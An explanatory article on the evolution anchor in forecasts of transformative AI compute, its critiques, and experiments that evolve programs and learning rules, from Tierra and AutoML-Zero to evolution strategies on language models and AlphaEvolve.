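In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or "transformative AI", is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation in full.

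Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split off from other complex organisms. That was about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation done in each of those seconds, she looked at nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Some 10²⁰ to 10²² of them are alive at any moment, and she assumed that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP/s. Taking the middle of the range gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's seven billion or so people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, come to almost as much, but for most of evolutionary history there were few people or none. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

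10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is the *evolution anchor*. The blogger Scott Alexander gives Cotra's total in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, but his 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵.

Cotra's 10⁴¹ is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The agreement is partly luck, because they counted different animals and assumed different amounts of computation per neuron. Cotra's estimate also assumes that engineers' designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra regarded it as a soft upper bound, reasoning that engineers should be able to do at least as well as a blind process.

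### What the count leaves out

A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, which depends on the world around it. Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would therefore have to simulate the world as well, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He is unsure how detailed the world would need to be, and his suggestions range from the video game Minecraft, which runs on a computer capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, to a whole planet in the detail of a modern atmospheric simulation.

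Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation simulated worlds would add over a billion years. Running Minecraft for that long would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware behind one existing atmospheric simulation would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible beside the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the brains. However, the Minecraft figure assumes that 10²¹ worms share one copy. If every worm needed its own, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. An intermediate option is to use as much computation for the world as for the brains, which would only double the total and would be enough for one computer capable of running Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface.

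Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the question and made little progress. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world would look much like nature. They think an artificial one that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient, and programs can already develop in settings that take very little computation to run, such as a theorem-prover's world of symbols.

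A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went much further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. What an animal learns in its lifetime does not enter its DNA. Natural selection acts on the whole organism in its surroundings, so on this view the neurons' activity deserves no special place in the count, and a true upper bound has to start from molecules. The post allows one operation per atom per second, with 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The post prints 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt take for a typing error.)

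The argument is right about what natural selection acts on, but there is little reason to use its figure of 10⁶⁰. Simulating an atom that interacts with its neighbours takes far more than one operation per second, so 10⁶⁰ isn't an upper bound even for the simulation the post describes. Moreover, engineers want a search that finds intelligence and have no reason to reproduce the position of every molecule in every leaf.

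Ege Erdil took a different route, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, and started from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the Sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, it is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a year's sunlight could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then made four deductions:

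- two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems are nowhere near the limit;
- two or three because most of the energy did not go into evolution;
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

He arrived at about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The deductions themselves allow anything from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶.

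Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to convert energy into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. This gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The result is a useful cross-check from a small part-time project, but it still depends on an estimate of how many FLOP a brain performs. It also does not answer Sempere's objection, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

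### How much luck could add

If intelligence on Earth was a lucky accident, estimates based on Earth alone understate the computation needed to evolve it. Erdil estimated the size of this correction using Carter's model of hard steps, in which the chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. He took his other inputs from Robin Hanson's later model of how alien civilisations spread through space. Its estimates are about six hard steps, plausibly between three and twelve, and one expanding civilisation for every 10²⁰ planets.

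If a planet like Earth has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, simulating 10²⁰ planets side by side would add twenty orders of magnitude to the computation. Simulating one planet for longer takes much less computation, because the chance of success rises with the nth power of the time, where n is the number of hard steps. The run must be about 10^(20/n) times as long, which is 10^6.7 for three hard steps, 10^3.3 for six and 10^1.7 for twelve. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 10⁴⁷ at most.

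He also gave an argument for making no correction. If every ability that matters for general intelligence appeared in the past 10 million years, and hard steps are typically 300 million years apart, then probably none of those abilities was a hard step. Someone who thinks the crucial luck lay in the design of the first neurons won't accept this argument. The figure of six orders of magnitude also depends on Hanson's model, because without that model the dates of evolutionary steps don't limit how improbable each step was.

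### What engineers could save

The remaining correction is in the opposite direction and may be the largest. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which it was inefficient at producing it. Big brains use energy and take a long time to mature, so a cleverer animal often leaves fewer descendants. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection was driven by unrelated competition, such as that between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. An engineer could also use a series of intelligence tests, each slightly harder than the last.

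Shulman and Bostrom expected these improvements to save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they did not know how many. They wrote that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude." Large savings are possible in principle. For example, when the error is smooth, gradient descent takes more than eight orders of magnitude less computation than testing a billion parameters one at a time.

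Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, suspects that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do. Brains have tangled feedback connections and change their wiring during life. If intelligence depends on such features, engineers who search a smaller space may save computation but miss the designs that work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research draws the opposite conclusion from evolution's inefficiency, and would cut the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%.

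### The gap to present training runs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor. If the largest runs have since grown fourfold, in line with the recent trend, the gap has narrowed by only 0.6 orders of magnitude.

Alexander's 2026 review gives growth rates from the research group Epoch AI that are close to those of Genewein and colleagues: about 3.6-fold a year for the computation in the largest runs, and 10.7-fold for effective compute, which includes a threefold gain from better algorithms. The table shows how long it would take to reach each version of the anchor from the 2025 level if those rates lasted.

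| Version of the anchor | FLOP needed | Orders of magnitude short | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, with 15 orders of savings | 10²⁶ | already passed | – | – |
| Cotra, with 10 orders of savings | 10³¹ | 4.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Cotra, with 5 orders of savings | 10³⁶ | 9.3 | 17 | 9 |
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 | 26 | 14 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10⁴⁵ | 18.3 | 33 | 18 |
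| Cotra, with six orders added for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 20.3 | 37 | 20 |
| Molecular simulation | 10⁶⁰ | 33.3 | 60 | 32 |

The lower rows are not realistic forecasts, because growth at these rates could hardly last that long. Fourteen years at 3.6-fold would multiply the computation in a training run 60 million times. Even if the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending would have to rise 200,000-fold. For a run that cost half a billion dollars in 2025, that means an increase to $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Algorithmic improvement may also reach a limit. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that Cotra assumed algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude, which would take about ten years at threefold a year.

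The savings would come from an evolutionary search designed to find intelligence, and nobody has used 10²⁶ FLOP on one. The large runs trained language models, so the top row doesn't show that AGI has arrived or that savings of 15 orders of magnitude are impossible. Savings of 25 orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the K computer could do in one second. If evolving a mind took that little computation, someone would probably have done it by accident. But subtracting the same 25 orders from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range leaves 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run of 2025.

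The estimate can shift by tens of orders of magnitude in either direction, so it can't help in choosing between 2030 and 2060 as the date for AGI. But anyone who is sure that AGI needs far more than 10⁴¹ FLOP still has to explain why engineers would search less efficiently than natural selection, why the simulated world would take so much computation, or how much luck Earth had. These positions are all defensible, but each needs its own argument.

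### How Cotra turned six anchors into a date

The evolution anchor was one of six in Cotra's report, and she did not rely on it much. Each anchor uses some feature of biology to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI published a summary of the method, from which most of these figures come:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical FLOP | Weight |
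|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training takes about what one brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
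| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that all six figures are much too low. (Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, while Alexander has them the other way round.)

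Cotra's estimate relied mainly on the three neural-network anchors. Alexander's 2022 review explains the calculation. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Cotra allowed an artificial one ten times as much, in case engineered designs are less efficient than evolved ones. At about ten operations per parameter, that means a network of 10¹⁵ parameters. Cotra then used scaling laws, which describe how the amount of data a network needs varies with its size, to estimate that training would take roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. The effects of a chess blunder may show within a minute, while those of a bad decision in founding a company may take years. Nobody knew which horizon general intelligence requires, so Cotra let H range from one second to a billion seconds.

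Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount of computation. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the richest country. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that these trends would multiply the effective compute of the largest projects by 10¹³ between 2020 and 2050. Spending accounts for six of those 13 orders of magnitude, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms for about three and a half each. The largest runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, so projects in 2050 would have the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP, more than most of her anchors require. Weighing all the anchors together, Cotra found a 10% chance of transformative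 AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. On the evolution anchor alone, the chance didn't reach 50% until about 2090.

### The objections and the error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for more than two decades, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to believe that the amount of computation in brains is a good guide to the amount AI needs, and he expected AGI to come from new ideas that would make calculations based on 2020's algorithms irrelevant. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian who tries to predict space travel from the growth of ocean liners, because the size of ships is easy to measure, when space travel actually depended on the rocket. Yudkowsky thought that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better approach first, so he didn't conclude that AGI was far away.

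Some of Cotra's defenders, including Carl Shulman, replied that new algorithms tend to appear soon after there is enough computing power to make them work, so hardware determines the rate of progress even when new ideas are necessary. In a 2026 review, Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has been mostly smooth, with no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The closest was the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more test-time search. The mostly smooth progress supports Cotra's choice of effective compute as a measure of progress, but it doesn't show that she correctly estimated how much AGI would require.

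The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper. If the price falls for long enough, any finite amount of computation becomes affordable, however strange the reasoning behind the estimate. Nostalgebraist added that another important input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was based on a single paper about image recognition. Cotra had written that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on that one.

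In the paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, equivalent to about 30% a year, because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many people were trying to beat. Epoch AI later measured progress at the frontier as about 200% a year, a halving every seven or eight months, so even the 16-month estimate would have been too slow. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and later research found much faster gains on hard tasks.

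In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model with five years of data. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year where they assumed 3.6-fold. Over a decade, effective compute would grow by about ten orders of magnitude at the observed rate, compared with about five and a half at the assumed rate. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

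In Crox's calculation, the faster growth accounts for only part of that shift, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from his estimate that AI systems could already automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research at the end of 2024, which lowered the computation the model requires for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox acknowledged that this percentage is hard to ground in data, so the 2030 date combines a measured trend with a rough judgement.

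Alexander tried changing the inputs in 2022 and found the forecast fairly stable, with the median moving only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster algorithmic progress along with a slower fall in prices and a spending limit one-tenth as high, and these changes partly cancelled each other out. He now thinks a formal analysis, varying each input over its plausible range, might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

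At the measured growth rate, the choice of anchor matters much less than it did in Cotra's version. Threefold algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025 makes the largest run of 2025 equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020's algorithms, which is already above the lifetime anchor. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2028, the medium one by about 2031, the long one in 2033 and evolution's 10⁴¹ in about 2037. Spending on the largest run would have to rise about a hundredfold above its 2025 level to reach the medium anchor, and some 20,000-fold to reach the evolution anchor, so the nearer dates depend much less on continued growth in investment than the last one. All these dates assume that a training run of the right size would produce AGI, an assumption Yudkowsky rejected.

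## Experiments that evolve programs and learning rules from scratch

Nobody has rerun the evolution of intelligence on a computer, and nobody could if it takes anything like 10⁴¹ FLOP. Since about 1990, researchers have run much smaller searches of the same kind, which start from almost nothing and improve programs or learning methods by varying and scoring them. The results give some idea of what such searches can find on existing hardware and where they stop improving.

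### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started a simulated computer called Tierra with a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing but copy itself, with occasional errors. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, mainly the oldest, so variants that copied themselves faster became more common without Ray writing an evaluator to score them. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites in turn. But the major novelties came early. Later variants were mostly shorter or faster versions of existing programs, and none of them did anything except reproduce.

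*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes a successor called Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Programs in Avida get extra processor time for completing small tasks, such as adding two numbers, and the extra time lets them copy themselves sooner. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical run, in which a grid holds up to 3,600 programs, and each copy overwrites one of its parent's eight neighbours and carries 0.85 mutations on average. Over 10,000 generations, that comes to at most 36 million programs, far fewer than the world's 10¹⁹ insects.

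In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski, with Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock, used Avida to test whether evolving a complex ability requires rewards for simpler ones along the way. Programs could gain processor time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. NAND was the only logic operation in Avida's instruction set, and EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

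Zero successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, but the contrast is large, and it is what we would expect from the bit-string example. Two other findings are more encouraging. No single simpler function was essential, so there were several routes to EQU. Some mutations on the successful lines were also harmful when they first appeared but later became part of the solution, so evolution can cross small gaps in the rewards. However, the researchers could list eight easier functions that led towards EQU, and nobody can make such a list for general intelligence.

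Evolution can produce an ability that the evaluator doesn't directly reward. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put Avida programs in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. One population evolved a way to count its own steps, although counting improved its fitness only indirectly.

### Evolving the problems as well

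Once programs can do everything that a fixed environment rewards, selection does little to make them more complex. One remedy is to let the challenges evolve too. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* found that Avida programs evolved more complex traits when parasites evolved alongside them.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), built at Uber in 2019 by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, evolves problems together with their solutions. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and the solutions are neural networks that control the walker. POET regularly makes altered copies of its courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It keeps a new course only if the course differs from the existing ones and is neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks. It also tests the networks from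 each course on the others, and replaces a course's network when another does better there.

In one POET run, a walker on flat ground shuffled along on one knee. POET transferred a copy to a course with stumps, where only an upright gait worked, and later transferred the copy's descendant back to the flat ground, where it outperformed the original. New walkers failed when the team trained them directly on the hardest courses that POET had solved. Training on a sequence of courses that grew steadily harder, directly towards the target, also failed for the hardest ones. Useful intermediate steps can therefore look unrelated to the goal, which makes it harder to plan a route to general intelligence but favours methods that generate many different problems at once.

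POET can only produce two-dimensional landscapes for a walker with a fixed body, so even its hardest courses never require language or tools. A 2020 version with a richer landscape generator kept producing new, solvable courses after the original had levelled off, which suggests that the generator was part of the limit. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and more complex results without settling down. Life on Earth seems to have done so for about four billion years. Nobody has built an artificial system that does, perhaps because the simulated worlds are too small, in which case more computation would help, or because nobody yet understands what keeps evolution going. There is also no agreed way to measure how close a system has come.

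### Rediscovering backpropagation

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved learning methods. Each candidate is a program with three parts. The first sets up the memory, the second makes a prediction about an example, and the third runs once the correct answer is available and can change the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as multiplying numbers, taking a sine or combining matrices. Real and colleagues limited the list to school mathematics and left out calculus and anything specific to machine learning. The search repeatedly picks ten programs at random, copies the best of them with a random change, and removes the oldest program in the population.

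Good programs are very rare in this space. Even when programs had only to fit a simple linear relationship and could use only the necessary operations, about one random program in 10⁷ beat a hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder.

To see whether a neural network could evolve, Real and colleagues used small "teacher" networks to label the data. With a single teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's parameters as constants. With 100 teachers, that shortcut no longer worked, and a two-layer network evolved together with code for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes for gradient descent. The search had a lot of help, because the researchers allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the number of instructions in each part of the program.

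They then removed these restrictions, started from empty programs and used a more realistic task, telling apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of objects. On full-sized versions of the images, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It contained several techniques researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to the input, normalising the size of each learning step and combining the parameters from different stages of training.

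This search used 10,000 processor cores for five days, or about 137 core-years. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, it tested roughly 10¹³ programs. The result slightly outperformed a type of network that dates from the 1980s. More computation helped in a reduced version of the experiment, where the share of runs that beat a plain neural network was zero with 10 processes, 10% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. But improvements to the search method mattered just as much, because without them the share was zero even with 1,000 processes.

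The search space also ruled out much of modern machine learning. It couldn't express convolution, the operation behind most image-recognition networks of the time. It had no loops either, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately.

### A learning rule found with gradients

A later project got much stronger results by giving up evolution. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a reinforcement-learning rule that a computer learned from experience. Such a rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. People normally write these rules as equations, but this one is a neural network, called the meta-network, which starts out random.

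Many agents play games and learn according to the current rule. The computer then works out how a small change to each parameter of the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance. It uses these estimates, called meta-gradients, to adjust the parameters. The project uses a large population of agents but does not mutate or select rules.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), on a scale where a human reference player scores 1. That was better than any earlier hand-designed rule. The more important test was training new agents on games that had played no part in finding the rule. These were ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections with very different images and controls, and later Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that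 the learned rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them on these benchmarks. A second version, Disco103, also learned from ProcGen and DMLab-30 and was stronger than Disco57.

The field has moved quickly. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reported a rule, learned from toy problems, that achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. As late as 2022, learned rules with little built-in structure had not beaten hand-designed ones. The results since then suggest that this part of AI research can improve with more computation and more varied training games. But people still designed the agents' networks, the method for training the rule and the part of the system that the rule controls, and every test was a game with a score.

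### What a single trial reveals

The two projects differ in how much they learn from each trial. The difference is easiest to calculate for an *evolution strategy*, a type of evolutionary algorithm that keeps one network and tries out many slightly altered copies. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as the network's list of parameters θ.
2. Make N copies of the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ is a small number, and score each copy.
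3. Move θ a little towards the changes that scored well, by adding a multiple of the average of (score × εᵢ).

If σ is small, a copy's score differs from the original network's by about σ(g·ε), where g is the list of true slopes and g·ε is the slope in the random direction ε. Each trial therefore gives only one number, the slope in one direction. The resulting estimate of g is (g·ε)ε. On average this equals g, but with d parameters its average squared length is (d + 2) times the squared length of g, so when d is large, nearly all of the estimate is noise.

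Averaging N trials divides the variance of the noise by N. If the score curves equally in every direction, the best possible step then gains

N/(N + d + 1)

of what a step along the true slopes would gain. With 30 trials, this is 23% for a network of 100 parameters, but only three hundred-millionths for a network of a billion. Getting half the gain would take about a billion trials, whereas backpropagation needs the computation of only about three.

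Larger networks also need smaller random changes to each weight. The total length of a random change is about σ√d, where σ is the typical size of the change to each weight and d is the number of weights, so the same σ moves a larger network further from its starting point. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that σ has to shrink faster than 1/√d for the method to approach the true gradient as networks grow.

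### Evolution strategies on language models

Given this arithmetic, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not train a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using only 30 altered copies per step on seven existing models with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

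The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, the two reinforcement-learning methods. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning got it no higher than 0.5%. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model but searched for the best reinforcement-learning settings for each one.

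This does not contradict the calculation, which assumes that the score curves equally in every direction. If it curves noticeably in only a few hundred directions, a number of about that size replaces d, and 30 trials provide a good deal of information. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest, as a possible explanation, that trained language models have few dimensions that matter, but they did not test this.

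The evolution strategy was also competing against reinforcement learning, which is weaker than ordinary gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a model gets one reward for a whole answer, and the training algorithm has to determine which of the many random word choices led to it. An evolution strategy makes its random changes to the model's parameters once, before the answer begins. In one theoretical analysis that Qiu and colleagues cite, the difficulty of exploring through actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, while the difficulty of exploring through parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. Long tasks with a single reward at the end are therefore the most favourable case for evolution strategies.

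Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a version of the method that trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster with large populations. It builds the random changes to each table of parameters from two narrow tables of random numbers, instead of drawing a separate number for every entry. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that can mean drawing 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The results on reasoning tasks were competitive with GRPO.

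Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, which is a better test of whether this kind of search could build an intelligent system. The network used only whole numbers, so ordinary gradient descent could not easily train it. With populations of up to 1,048,576, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network trained with a basic form of gradient descent. But the two networks had different designs, and both results are poor, since strong language models need less than one bit per byte. They found that training from scratch required very large populations. Thirty copies were enough for Qiu and colleagues because gradient descent had already done most of the training.

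Work in 2026 has mostly refined the technique. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut with thin strips adds very little noise, about 0.1% in a table 4,096 numbers wide. They also introduce a version that needs one trial per random direction instead of two. Given equal time, it did better than the original in 11 of 14 tests on existing models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks that communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, which have no usable slopes. Evolution strategies are becoming a practical choice for such networks and for tasks with sparse rewards, but using them to build a capable model from scratch still takes a great deal of computation.

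### Will people or search design the learning algorithm?

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, argued in 2019 that search is likely to be the faster route to general AI. In his view, most researchers follow a "manual path" of looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and someone will eventually have to combine what may be hundreds of them into a working system. He instead proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automatically learn the design of the network, the learning algorithm and the problems to train on.

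Clune argues mainly from the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough computation. He also cites evolution as proof that such a process can work. He acknowledges that the process could need an enormous amount of computation, but he expects engineers to find shortcuts. Each of the three parts now has some experimental support, but only separately and on a small scale. Clune has since worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that rewrites its own code.

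In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, took the opposite view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He distinguishes the outer search, such as natural selection, from the inner algorithm it finds, such as the brain. He expects automated search to tune parts of an AGI, but doubts that it will do the main design work and produce a learning algorithm that its programmers do not understand.

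His most important reason is that the search would take too long. To score an inner algorithm that learns about the world from scratch, the outer search has to let it learn. People take years to do this, and Byrnes thinks an early AGI would need at least weeks or months, so the search would get very little information in any reasonable period. If each run takes a month and a project can test 1,000 candidates at once, choosing the best one provides at most about 10 bits a month, or 1,200 bits in ten years. Byrnes expects the programmers to look at each result and work out improvements themselves long before then.

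He also argues that people are good at designing learning algorithms, which rest on a few general principles, and that search is better suited to tasks like recognising a truck, which involve many details but take little time to test. He expects an algorithm that emerges inside a large network to run far more slowly than one written as ordinary code, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Another commenter on his post thought the slowdown would be well below tenfold if engineers chose a network that suited their hardware.

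The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied that the post was "pretty strawmanish" and ignored research that already did what Byrnes considered implausible. He mentioned AutoML-Zero, Clune's proposal and a 2021 project in which, he said, evolution had invented temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes answered that the evolved part was a single formula containing at most 104 bits of information. People had written the thousands of lines of code around it and had deliberately made sure the search space included temporal-difference learning.

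AutoML-Zero is a better example for Gwern, because its programs contained no ready-made learning method. But the amount of computation it needed supports Byrnes. The best program has about 17 instructions, or roughly 250 bits, once the redundant ones are removed. Finding them took about 10¹³ trials, each lasting a fraction of a millisecond. If each trial had lasted one second, the search would have taken more than 300,000 core-years. To avoid needing that much computation, a search has to use short tests that predict how well an algorithm will do on long tasks. AutoML-Zero had trouble with this even in going from small images to larger ones. Some programs calculated their learning rate in a way that happened to suit the small images, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

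The rule learned in 2025 is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's argument. He had written that attempts to learn a learning algorithm had not led to state-of-the-art results, but this one did. Its meta-gradients provide information about every parameter of the rule, so his estimate of a few dozen bits does not apply. The rule is also a neural network that its creators can only partly interpret. But the agents learned quickly enough for the computer to measure the effect of each change, and nobody has shown that the method works when the benefits take months to appear. Byrnes's limit also matters less when a language model proposes the changes, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, because each proposal draws on what people already know.

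Several commenters thought the outer search had already produced a learning algorithm. Gradient descent had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to predict text, and the trained model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Byrnes replied that such a model could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training, partly because its prompt had a limited length. One commenter agreed that progress had been disappointing, but concluded only that the fully automated approach might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. In effective compute, the largest training run of 2025 had passed 10²⁸, and at the recent growth rate the largest runs would reach 10³³ in about 2029.

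## Evolutionary search guided by language models

AutoML-Zero, which edited programs at random, needed about 10¹³ trials. When a language model writes the edits, a few thousand trials can be enough, and recent systems can succeed with a few dozen. Searches of this kind have improved on mathematical records that stood for decades, and Google uses one to run its data centres. People still have to supply the evaluator, which matters more for AGI than the number of trials does.

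### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system, which Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a program that runs, however badly, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return several scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, adds a few other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt. The prompt can also contain scores, equations, research papers and advice from the user.
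3. A language model proposes an edit by quoting a block of the parent's code and writing a replacement for it. In the 2025 version, a small, fast model supplied a large number of edits and a bigger one supplied occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. The tests can get harder in stages, so that a broken or weak program fails early and wastes little computation.
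5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

The database also has to preserve variety, or the descendants of one early success would soon crowd out the other programs. AlphaEvolve's database combines two older ideas to do this. It divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, and it borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best one of each kind.

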